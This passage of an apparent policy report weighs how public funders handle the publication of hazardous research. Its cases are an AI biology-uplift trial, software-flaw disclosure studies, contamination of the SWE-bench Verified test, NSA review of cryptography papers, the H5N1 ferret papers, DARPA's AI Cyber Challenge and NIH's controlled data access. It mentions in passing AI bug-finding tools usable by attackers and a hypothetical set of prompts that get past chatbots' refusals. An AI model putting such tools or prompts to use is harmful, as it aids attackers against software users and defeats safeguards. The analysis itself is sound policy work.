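Five people completed the core tasks with the web alone, so public material was already enough for a few determined beginners. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn practical skills, such as keeping samples sterile or judging whether cells look healthy, better from a demonstration than from text. If so, one more paper would probably help a novice little. It might help a trained biologist much more, but the trial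 excluded anyone with more than two weeks' relevant experience.

AI may also make a paper more useful to an attacker, because a chatbot can explain a difficult publication to someone who could not otherwise follow it. The trial cannot test this, and the chatbots in it are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case. They also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

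The trial helps to interpret tests such as WMDP. Ren and colleagues found that stronger models know more hazardous material, but strong models in the trial gave novices modest help at most and often produced wrong genetic sequences when asked for specifics. A funder who relied on knowledge scores alone would probably overestimate the harm from novices.

Hong and colleagues also had to decide whether to publish. They consulted an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, which assessed the risks of publication and authorised it. The two funders, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) and Sentinel Bio, each had one representative on the board. Neither of the British grant schemes promised prepublication review by subject experts.

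### Attacks on published software flaws

Computer security offers better evidence on publication itself, because researchers can watch attackers react. Someone who finds a flaw in a program can tell only its maker, or can publish the details at once, whether or not a repair (a patch) exists. Publishing at once is called full disclosure. Supporters say it forces companies to write patches quickly, while opponents say it leaves users exposed in the meantime.

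Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, give a short model of how disclosing a flaw affects attacks. Suppose an attacker tries *k* machines at random, a share *n* of all machines has the flaw, and a share *θ* of those has the patch. The expected number of successes is *k* × *n* × (1 − *θ*). For example, an attacker who tries 1,000 machines can expect 300 successes if half of all machines have the flaw and 40% of those have the patch. Publication tells more attackers about the flaw, but it also leads some users to take precautions, which lowers *n*. A patch raises *θ*, but attackers can study it to find the flaw. The model therefore can't predict whether attacks will rise or fall.

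Arora and colleagues used recordings from 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, so almost any traffic they receive is suspicious. They chose 328 flaws at random from a public catalogue and counted attempts to exploit each one in nine periods between November 2002 and December 2003. Because the catalogue showed when each flaw became public, they could count attacks made while it was still secret. Their estimates depended heavily on the method.

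| Method | Publishing a secret flaw | Patching a published flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Change over time, compared with other flaws | 0.74 more attacks a day | 0.48 fewer attacks a day |
| Regression with a separate baseline for each flaw | 0.11 more attacks a day | 0.17 more attacks a day |
| Model that allows for time since publication and patching | A jump, then a decline | About 31 fewer attacks a day |

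The most reliable finding is that publication increased attacks under every method. Patching reduced attacks under two methods and increased them under the third. The figure of 31 is hard to believe, because the honeypots recorded well under one attack per flaw per day on average, and only about four a day in periods when a flaw was attacked. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, so a few popular ones could account for all the results. Honeypots also miss attackers who choose a particular victim.

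Arora and colleagues found that attackers took an average of 40 days to start exploiting a flaw published without a patch, but 16 days when the patch came out with it. They infer that the patch helped attackers to write their tools. The comparison is rough, because companies may first patch their most widely used products, which attackers also prefer. Even so, it weakens the idea that a grantee can safely publish a defence first and the attack months later, since a detailed defence may show a skilled reader what the attack was.

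Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that disclosing a vulnerability made a software company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. This supports the argument for full disclosure, although threatening to disclose after a deadline might have much of the same effect with less exposure.

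A later study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compares fully disclosed flaws with flaws disclosed through a more limited channel. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws spread faster, reached more of the target systems and were more likely to start soon after the report. According to a course summary from Temple University, the total number of attacks did not change, but attackers concentrated them in a shorter period near the beginning.

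The same number of attacks can do more damage if they come early, before users have installed the patch. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on machines that all originally had the flaw, and 80% of the machines are unpatched in the first month and 20% afterwards. If 300 of the attempts come in the first month under the limited channel, 380 succeed in total. If full disclosure leads attackers to make 600 of the 1,000 attempts in the first month, 560 succeed. But if full disclosure also speeds up patching, so that 50% of machines are unpatched in the first month and 10% afterwards, only 340 succeed, fewer than under the limited channel. These numbers are invented, but they show why comparing the two policies requires data on both attacks and patching.

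Publishing a weakness in an AI model that people have downloaded hardly raises *θ*, because the developer cannot repair those copies. The relevant finding is then that publication increases attacks. But that finding comes from ordinary software of more than twenty years ago, and the same people may not attack AI safeguards at the same rate.

### Test questions that models have already seen

Publication can spoil a test without helping any criminal. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability that OpenAI released in August 2024. Its 500 problems came from real bug reports in 12 open-source projects. A model receives a report and the program's code from before the repair, and must write a repair that passes hidden checks. To choose the problems, OpenAI paid experienced engineers to review 1,699 candidates, with three engineers reviewing each, and kept the ones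 that seemed fair.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons. One concerns publication, and the other is that many of the checks were faulty. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and they found serious defects in 59.4% of the problems. About a third of the 138 had checks that rejected correct repairs because they demanded one particular way of writing the code. Others had checks for things that the problem description never mentioned.

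The reason that does concern publication is contamination, meaning that the problems or their answers had entered the models' training data. OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible without inside knowledge. It then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce some of the original repairs or wording exactly. In one case Gemini needed only the problem's identification code. Because the questioning model had access to the answers and might have revealed them, OpenAI had a further model check the strongest examples for leaks.

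The audit shows that contamination happened, and OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it does not estimate how many points they gained. If a model solves 60% of new problems and 90% of familiar ones, and a third of the test is familiar, it scores 70%. The score alone would not distinguish it from a better model that solves 70% of new problems. OpenAI sells one of the models and created the test, but its evidence is more credible because it counts against the company's own past scores.

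Holding back the finished test would not have prevented this, because the bug reports, the repairs and the release notes describing them were already public. The biology questions in WMDP had the same weakness. A funder worried about contamination should first ask whether a grantee will write original questions or collect existing ones. Original questions cost more, but a funder can budget for them at the start.

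Contamination makes a model look more dangerous on a test of hazardous knowledge but safer on a test of refusals, because the model may refuse the familiar prompts and still answer similar ones. A duty to release every question therefore does more damage to tests of behaviour, such as refusals, which are the tests companies are most likely to cite when they claim that a product is safe.

But secrecy also makes a test's faults harder to find. Three expert reviews of every problem in SWE-bench Verified had missed its faulty checks, and outsiders can find such faults only in questions they can read. Users of a secret test have to trust its authors. When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which it had not written. OpenAI later audited that test too, which was possible because 731 of its problems were public.

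An openness condition could allow a partly withheld test, like the one Li and colleagues made, as long as outsiders received the scoring program and enough questions to judge its quality. For the published part, OpenAI recommends that test makers put files behind a password to keep out web scrapers. It also urges developers to remove from their training data any test marked with a canary string, an unusual piece of text inserted to make the test easy to find. Both measures depend on developers' cooperation, and neither helps once someone has copied the questions onto an ordinary web page.

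A release condition should also allow for how quickly a test becomes obsolete. SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months. On the public problems of SWE-Bench Pro, the best models went from solving 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Much of that gain may be real, since the models improved greatly over the same period, but a test that most models nearly pass no longer distinguishes between them. The British Alignment Project recommends projects of 6 to 24 months, so a test could be obsolete before the grant that paid for it ends. A funder who requires release should therefore include money for new questions in the same agreement.

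## Three cases of public funding for risky results: cryptography, bird flu and automated bug-finding

Without a study that compares released results with similar withheld ones, the closest substitute is to follow particular decisions from the grant to the consequences. In three well-documented American cases, a public agency paid for research that could help attackers as well as defenders. The agencies settled the terms of publication at different stages. In cryptography they did so while they were considering the grants, in bird flu after the papers had reached the journals, and in automated bug-finding before the deciding round of a contest.

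### Cryptography, 1977 to 1982

In the 1970s American academics, some of them with NSF grants, began to publish new methods of encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the intended recipient can read it. Their work worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and deciphers foreign governments' communications and protects secret American ones. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) traces the dispute to 1975, when an NSF grantee asked whether only NSA could legally fund cryptography. NSF's lawyers found no basis for such a restriction.

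In May 1977 two NSA officials visited NSF, and a programme officer there agreed to send NSA the cryptography proposals for comment. NSF would still make the decision, and it would not accept advice against a project unless NSA gave its reasons. The 2024 British safety grants had no comparable arrangement, since UKRI could agree to secrecy without asking the institute whose staff test AI systems.

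Two episodes soon made researchers suspicious of NSA. One concerned a symposium planned for 1977 by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society. Joseph Meyer, a member, wrote to warn the society that the speakers might break the law on arms exports. He gave only his home address, but he worked for NSA. Martin Hellman, a Stanford researcher, had already tried to avoid NSA's areas of interest, but its staff would not tell him what they were. The society held the symposium anyway, and professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them. The government took no action. Admiral Inman, NSA's director, later denied any attempt at suppression and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

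The other episode began in October 1977, when the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device that George Davida, a professor there, had invented. Six months later the patent office ordered him to keep it secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no reason or end date and did not tell him how to appeal, although Congress had created a right of appeal in 1951. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and wide press coverage, the government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October.

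The dispute reached NSF's own grants in the summer of 1980, when Inman wrote to NSF about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of the RSA encryption method. NSA had concluded that the probable results would seriously harm national security if published, and it suggested that both men contact NSA about funding instead. If they had, NSA would have set the terms of their funding.

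NSF kept both projects but added a condition. It awarded Adleman his grant on 9 December 1980 with a clause that required him to tell NSF immediately about any result that might need classification and to let NSF review it before he published. He had to hold the paper back for up to 60 days during the review. If the reviewers classified the result, he had to help the government secure the related notes and papers.

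This clause was more precise than anything in the British agreements. It specified whom the grantee had to notify, made classification the only ground for secrecy and limited the delay. Its weaknesses were that NSF depended on the grantee to recognise a dangerous result and that the reviewers could only classify the work or release it.

MIT, where Rivest worked, objected that the clause conflicted with its policy on cryptographic research. It also thought the clause unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography results to NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. NSF and MIT negotiated new wording, and Rivest received his grant on 25 September 1981, more than nine months after Adleman received his. MIT was able to negotiate for that long, but a small charity or start-up probably could not. AISI also told applicants to its Alignment Project that the terms were typically not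 negotiable.

NSA had serious reasons to worry about publication. It was designing equipment that it expected to use until 2030, and some machines still in service dated from shortly after the Second World War, so a published advance could shorten the working life of many codes at once. It also feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, or learn that their existing ones were weak. But Wallerstein also writes that too much secrecy could itself damage national security, because businesses were coming to depend on electronic communication and needed strong encryption to protect it.

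The American Council on Education, which represents universities, sought a compromise by setting up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 with NSF money. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered compulsory review of every cryptography paper but rejected it, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme.

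Under the scheme they proposed, NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It would return each one promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five. NSA's director would choose two members and the president's science adviser would choose three. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or comply. Only Davida dissented. He thought reviewers could not easily separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

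By 1982 NSA had handled about 46 papers under these procedures. It found a security problem in two, and in both cases everyone involved accepted the solution. The field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so the scheme probably reached at least a fifth of them. This is encouraging, but authors who distrusted NSA could choose not to take part, and their papers might have differed from the rest. NSA was not satisfied, because it worried that a single "blockbuster" paper could get through and do serious damage. The harmlessness of the other 44 papers is weak evidence against that risk.

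Wallerstein warns against assuming that the scheme would work elsewhere. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who mostly knew each other, and few of their papers caused problems. NSA also used cryptography every day and could judge a paper's importance, which few agencies can do in their own fields. AISI may be able to do this for AI safety, since it tests advanced models itself, but it would face many more papers from people it does not know.

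Wallerstein wrote his account for a National Academies panel chaired by Dale Corson, whose 1982 report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, became known as the Corson report. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) summarises the panel's conclusions. The panel believed that "security through secrecy" would discourage research and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm security. It recommended limits on the use of contract clauses to control scientific information, and the government's 1985 directive on fundamental research took a similar position. In April 1982, President Reagan had signed an executive order that left the first judgement about a sensitive result to the grantee, much as Adleman's clause had.

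Outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA was right about the harm, because an agency that loses the ability to read a foreign government's messages doesn't announce it. The commercial benefits of strong encryption, by contrast, are visible to everyone.

### The H5N1 papers, 2011 to 2012

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it but does not spread easily between them. In 2006 NIH asked a panel of experts to set priorities for H5N1 research, and the panel recommended studying how the virus might start spreading from person to person. NIH then funded several projects, including one led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and another led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the universities of Wisconsin–Madison and Tokyo.

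*Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, which Scientific American reprinted from *Nature*, reports that the 2006 panel thought carefully about keeping the virus inside the laboratory, but one member recalled that concern about misuse of the results "didn't really surface". No rule required anyone to raise the possibility of misuse. In 2007, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which the government created after the anthrax letters of 2001, recommended that agencies identify such projects early and develop ways to restrict publication. The government did little to carry out the recommendation because scientists resisted the extra procedures.

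By 2011 both teams had written papers reporting modified viruses that spread between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. On 12 October eight NSABB members received copies with instructions to destroy them after review. The rest of the 22 voting members joined the review, and over five and a half weeks they held more than 24 hours of conference calls. On 21 November they recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. The board had never recommended such a restriction before. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees NIH, said in late December that it would follow the advice.

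However, nobody had a system for sharing the details with approved people. The government would have had to decide who qualified, who would hold the data and which laws applied, while two journals waited. NIH's director, Francis Collins, told the board in March 2012 that export-control rules and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to build such a system quickly. Officials also worried about damaging a 2011 international agreement on sharing flu samples. Countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, might conclude that the United States was keeping useful information from them.

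Opinion was also shifting towards publication. In February the World Health Organization convened a group of mostly flu researchers, who recommended publishing both papers in full. Fouchier and Kawaoka explained there that their viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets, which many people had not understood. They then revised their papers, and NIH asked the board to meet on 29 and 30 March to review them again.

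The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The members had read the same Fouchier manuscript and questioned him about it, but they disagreed about both its harm and its benefit. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), most members thought that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and could improve the monitoring of wild viruses. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper would enable misuse directly. They also doubted its benefit, because monitoring systems were too slow to catch a dangerous strain before it spread, and because the mutations that arise in nature might differ from those in the laboratory.

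The board's shift between November and March may partly reflect a change in its options rather than in its views on openness. By March it could recommend only full publication or none. Its acting chairman, Paul Keim, and several colleagues said afterwards that they would still have preferred to publish with controlled access to some of the data, so the 12 votes for publication may include several people who wanted restriction but could not have it. The whole board also called for a way to give sensitive findings to people with a legitimate need.

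The process had other faults. NIH managed the board and had paid for the research, and some members held NIH grants. Michael Imperiale, who favoured publishing both papers, admitted that the risk of offending the funder had crossed his mind, but said he had followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute for infectious diseases, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous". Michael Osterholm complained that the March presentations were one-sided, which the NIH official in charge of the board disputed. David Relman, who voted against publication, said he had too little time to assess new data. Because all the members heard the same briefings, their errors were probably not independent, which makes a majority vote a weaker safeguard.

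In April, *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (Collins, 2012) announced that the government agreed to full publication. The American decision did not settle the matter for Fouchier, a grantee abroad, because the Dutch government was still reviewing his work. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May and Fouchier's in June.

### From bird flu to the rules of 2026

The bird flu case convinced the American government to look for risky projects before they produced papers. The government issued its first policy on 29 March 2012, while the board was still being briefed, and has changed the rules several times since. The table draws mainly on the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). "Gain of function" means giving an organism a new or stronger ability, and the policies cover only dangerous cases of it.

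| Date | Step | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | First policy on dual-use research of concern | Told agencies to identify and monitor risky projects they fund |
| 2014 | Policy for research institutions | Gave universities and other institutions a part in the oversight |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | Stopped new money for selected work on flu, SARS and MERS; NIH's infectious-disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions |
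| 2017 | Guidance on potential pandemic pathogens | Allowed funding again after a special review, which only HHS set up |
| 2024 | Single policy covering both kinds of research | Due to start on 6 May 2025 |
| 5 May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Suspended potentially dangerous projects and ordered a new policy |
| July 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | Banned federal money for a defined class of work and replaced the earlier policies |

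The review that HHS set up in 2017 seems to have had little effect. According to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine critical of the system, the review panel saw only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. This could mean that few projects were dangerous, or that few dangerous projects reached the panel, because the funding agency first had to decide that a project met the definition. NIH reportedly decided that a coronavirus project it funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell outside both the 2014 pause and the 2017 rules, and critics still dispute that decision.

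The May 2025 order came one day before the 2024 policy was due to start, when universities had already prepared for it. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, which put the deadline in early September 2025. The government released the replacement almost 11 months late, on 28 July 2026 (NIH, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

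The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars agencies from funding work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven listed ways and could have serious consequences for society. Agencies can fund a project that only might have such a result after a single independent body has reviewed it, normally within 90 days. Applicants must state in writing whether their work falls into either category, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative statements. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

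These rules cover projects more than papers. A researcher has to describe the precautions in a letter to a journal only if the journal asks, and the government merely suggests that editors consider stricter review. An agency can do more through the risk plan it requires for a reviewed project, which may include warning journals before submission and managing how the team shares information. The government also counts an information hazard among the possible serious consequences, so a project could in principle fail review because of what its paper would reveal.

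One rule would transfer well to AI safety grants. If a funded project unexpectedly meets the definition of banned work, the lead researcher must stop and tell the agency within 24 hours. This partly covers a situation the British agreements leave open, in which a harmless-looking project produces something hazardous. The rule stops the experiment but does not settle what happens to the results already in hand.

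The ban does not cover purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country or organisation on a list of concern. Outside that exception, a federally funded team could therefore publish such software without going through the new review. The White House science office will instead convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI.

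Scientists disagree about the policy. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes it and reads it as prohibiting experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control, thinks it could be too lax or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, believes it is meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general. The article also reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some involve antibodies rather than a pathogen.

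Both complaints arise because the government defined the banned work broadly and left the criteria for later. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urges agencies to adopt objective criteria for such work. An "unless hazardous" exception in a grant agreement has the same weakness.

The 2025 suspension lasts until agencies have issued detailed guidance and the review body exists. One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue the guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. The suspension was apparently still in force in early October 2026. The ban applies only to federal funding, and the Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens is done in the private sector. Private companies do a much larger share of AI research,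 so a condition on public grants would cover less of it.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2025

DARPA, by contrast, set its release terms before it knew how well any of the bug-finding systems worked. It required the finalists to publish theirs. A team that disliked this could stay out of the contest, so the strongest objections may have come from firms that never entered and left no record.

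Forty-two teams competed in the semi-final, and seven reached the 2025 final. The finalists' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, looking for flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source software. Systems scored by submitting an input that made the program fail, or a patch that repaired the flaw without breaking anything else.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68% of all planted flaws and 80% of those found). DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number, so early news reports give lower percentages. In the semi-final a year earlier, teams had found 37%. The average task cost about $152, and teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average.

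The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied 11 patches for them. DARPA arranged for the software's developers to learn of these flaws privately. The developers had already found and repaired one of the 18 on their own during the contest. This shows that others may find the same flaw at about the same time, though one case can't show how often that happens.

#### How much the released systems added

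A bug-finding program benefits defenders more than attackers only if defenders can fix the bugs it finds. DARPA's scoring helped by awarding up to three times as many points for a patch as for proof that a bug existed. But users take time to install patches, and an attacker with the same program can exploit the bugs in the meantime.

*SoK* provides some evidence of what the systems could do beyond existing tools. It reports a test of an ordinary fuzzer, a program that feeds software unusual inputs until something breaks, on the same planted flaws. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63, while the teams together found 54, including at least 20 that the fuzzer missed. The teams' advantage was much larger in Java, where the fuzzer found only 4 of 23 flaws, than in C, where it found 30 of 40.

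The researchers also gave the flaws to Claude Code, a general-purpose programming assistant, using a model from February 2025. It correctly patched 33 of the 63 for about $120 in model fees. This comparison favors the simple tools, because the fuzzer ran only on parts of the software known to contain a flaw and Claude Code received an input that triggered each flaw, while the competing systems had to find everything themselves. Still, an attacker in 2025 could already do about half of the work with tools that anyone could download or rent.

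Unreliability held the systems back more than a lack of ideas did. Team Atlanta won by a wide margin partly because its nearest rivals stopped working midway through the final. Another system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw and then crashed. *SoK* concludes that a system that applied only the basic techniques, but did so reliably, would have finished in the top three. The unreliability makes the released code less immediately useful to an unskilled attacker, who would first have to get it running, and less useful to a hospital with one computer technician.

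#### Use and misuse after release

DARPA and ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research, added $1.4 million in prizes to encourage defenders to use the free systems. Sabin (2025), in *New competition spawns a lifeline for critical infrastructure security*, reports that the teams would receive this money in stages, as they showed that operators of critical infrastructure were using the tools. ARPA-H offered another $20 million to adapt them for medical devices and other health technology, and the organisers met regularly with more than 40 government agencies. These are plans and incentives, and the AI Cyber Challenge's *Open Source Archive* gives no figures on who has used the systems.

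Misuse is harder still to observe. Nobody has to register before downloading open-source software, and a victim who discovers an attack can rarely tell which program found the weakness. A lack of reports would therefore be weak evidence that attackers had not used the systems. DARPA could have asked the teams to record downloads, which would have measured interest but would not have distinguished defenders from attackers.

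The added hazard also depends on what an attacker could do without the released code, which has changed since August 2025. Most of the systems use commercial language models to reason about software, and those models have become much better at programming, judging by the rise in SWE-Bench Pro scores. An attacker with a strong model in late 2026 probably needs less specialised code around it than the finalists did. If so, the code DARPA released adds less to that attacker's ability each year, and controlling the model matters more than controlling the code.

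There is reason to doubt this, because the released systems can use newer models too, and the combination might be stronger than either part alone, as the finalists' results in Java suggest. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by running a released system and an ordinary programming assistant on the same flaws with the same recent model to see how much the system adds. They would need new flaws, because DARPA published the old ones and recent models may have been trained on them.

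The dependence on commercial models also leaves one control in place after release, because the company that runs the model can notice suspicious requests and refuse them. DARPA and the teams cannot do this with code that people have copied. The control weakens if an attacker can run a capable model on their own computer.

On balance, the decision to release seems right for this contest. Simple tools could already find about half of the planted flaws, the systems produced repairs as well as proofs, and open-source developers could not have afforded to build them. But DARPA set the release condition before it had any of this evidence. If a system had turned out to break into well-protected networks on its own, the rules would still have required its release.

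### What three cases can support

In cryptography, one grant in 1980 carried a review clause with a firm time limit, and researchers agreed to a solution for two sensitive papers under a voluntary scheme. In automated bug-finding, all seven of DARPA's finalists honoured a release condition they had accepted in advance. In the bird flu case, the government had a good reason to share results selectively but could not devise a way to do it in four months.

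The cases give much weaker support to claims about which policy works best. They differ in the kind of danger, the number of researchers and the decade, so the timing of the condition is only one possible explanation for why DARPA's release went smoothly and the bird flu papers caused a dispute. The three cases are also well known because they became public. If a funder and a grantee once quietly agreed to withhold a result and it worked, there would probably be no article about it, which may be why all three cases ended mostly in publication.

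Years without a disaster are also weak evidence that publishing a result was safe. If publication created a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of getting through the 14 years from 2012 to 2026 without one would still be about 87%. A funder cannot learn the size of a rare, severe risk by publishing and waiting, so it has to judge the risk from how the result could be used and who could repair the damage.

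## Controlled access: how sensitive results are shared with approved people

In the bird flu case, American officials wanted to share the methods only with approved scientists but found they had no way to do so. Governments do run such arrangements for military research, personal data and official statistics, and a few AI safety researchers have set up small ones. These arrangements differ in who applies, who decides, what people sign, what leaves the system and what the penalties are for a breach.

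### Sorting research before it starts

The simplest way to control results is to decide in advance which projects need control. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), better known as NSDD-189, sets the American rule for this. It covers "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, as opposed to proprietary work and product development. Each agency decides whether to classify the work before it awards a grant. Unclassified work stays open unless a statute restricts it. Agencies must also review their grants periodically, so they can classify a project later.

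Reagan's officials feared that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology, but they accepted the Corson panel's finding that universities contributed little to the losses. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, an editorial in *Physics Today*, called the directive a milestone. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was warier and pointed to a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum. The exception for statutes is a weak point because export-control laws are statutes.

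The definition also makes a hazard condition awkward for an American funder. Under the export regulations, research normally does not count as fundamental while the researchers accept a restriction on publishing it, but it counts again once the restriction ends. If the technology is on the control list, a university that agreed to hold back a result might therefore need an export licence before a foreign student could work on it. This is one reason American universities often refuse publication restrictions altogether.

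The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes the directive as still current but sees signs that the government is narrowing its protection for projects or collaborators that pose higher security risks. Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* (2026) describes one such step, a revised list of factors that military funders have used since March 2026 to check fundamental research proposals for foreign influence before making an award. The check covers who does the research, not what they may publish, so a project can pass it and still produce a hazardous paper.

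Defence contracts that fall outside fundamental research carry prepublication review. Under the standard clause, DFARS's *Disclosure of Information* (2016), the contractor must ask at least 10 business days before release and must name the information, the medium and the purpose. The Department of Defense cut the notice period from 45 days to 10 business days in 2013. The government's contracting officer decides, but the clause sets no criteria for the decision and no deadline for the answer, both of which Adleman's 1980 grant included. A university working as a subcontractor must send its request through the main contractor, which may be a company with its own reasons to oppose release. The clause names no penalty, so the government would rely on ordinary contract remedies, up to ending the contract.

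Since 2010, American agencies have used the label "controlled unclassified information" for government information that is sensitive but not secret. Recipients need a lawful government purpose but not a security clearance. Each category must rest on a law, a regulation or a government-wide policy, so an agency cannot use the label merely because a result looks dangerous.

Defence contractors who hold such information must follow NIST SP 800-171, a standard with 110 security requirements, and must report computer break-ins within 72 hours. In July the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, kept this standard but suspended the next phase of a certification scheme, which was due in November. That phase would have sent outside assessors to many contractors, who can now continue to assess themselves. False assurances can lead to costly settlements.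 In 2024 Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million to settle claims that it had not met the requirements on defence and NASA contracts.

### Genetic data for approved users

NIH's database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP) is a better model for sharing with outsiders because NIH built it to give them access. It holds genetic and health data on volunteers who could be harmed if someone identified them. It is large and well documented, but it protects privacy and was not designed for findings that an attacker could use.

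A senior researcher submits an application that describes the project and names the colleagues and the head of computing who will handle the data. Students and postdoctoral fellows can use the data under supervision but cannot apply. An official with authority to bind the university must approve the application before it goes to a committee of federal employees. According to NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*, the committee can approve the request, reject it or send it back for revision. The committee mainly checks whether the project fits the uses the volunteers agreed to and whether it could harm a group, for example through stigma.

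The university and the researcher then enter a one-year agreement with NIH. They promise to use the data only for the approved project, not to try to identify anyone, and not to pass the data or anything derived from it to people outside the application. They must report a leak within 24 hours and send a detailed account within three business days. They must also tell NIH within 24 hours if they realise the research could seriously harm the volunteers or national security. NIH publishes each approved researcher's name, institution and project summary, and encourages users to publish their findings.

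Someone who breaks the agreement can lose access to all of NIH's controlled genetic data, which is a heavy penalty for a geneticist. A violation can also lead to a retraction. In 2009 a Yale group retracted a paper from a leading journal because it had used dbGaP data before an embargo ended.

NIH (2026) counts an average of 4,430 requests a year from 1,123 researchers. It puts the federal cost at $7.5 million a year, or about $1,700 a request, though that money also pays for registering and storing data. According to an undated NIH presentation on the policy it adopted in 2014, NIH had approved 20,272 of the 30,374 requests made since 2007, or about two-thirds. Some of the rest would still have been under review or back with the applicant. By then, 3,597 researchers from 41 countries had made requests, and their work had led to more than 920 publications.

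From 25 January 2025, NIH required users of its controlled-access data to attest that their computers met NIST SP 800-171, the security standard for defence contractors. A month earlier, COGR (2024), an association of research universities, had warned its members that the change was major and that NIH was unlikely to postpone it.

NIH then had to decide how to handle AI models trained on the data, since a model can memorise and repeat some of its training data. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) treats a generative model trained on controlled data, including its weights, as a derivative of the data. Approved users may build such a model if NIH has approved that use, but they may share it only with other approved users and must delete it when the project closes. Pasting the data into a public chatbot also breaks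 the agreement. NIH described these limits as temporary, and two months later it asked researchers how to limit leaks without stifling useful tools, in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025).

A safety funder would soon face the same problem. Suppose a grantee trains a filter on 10,000 prompts that get past chatbots' refusals. If the funder restricts the prompts and copies NIH's rule, the filter is restricted too, even though it is the part defenders need.

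### Bringing the researcher to the data

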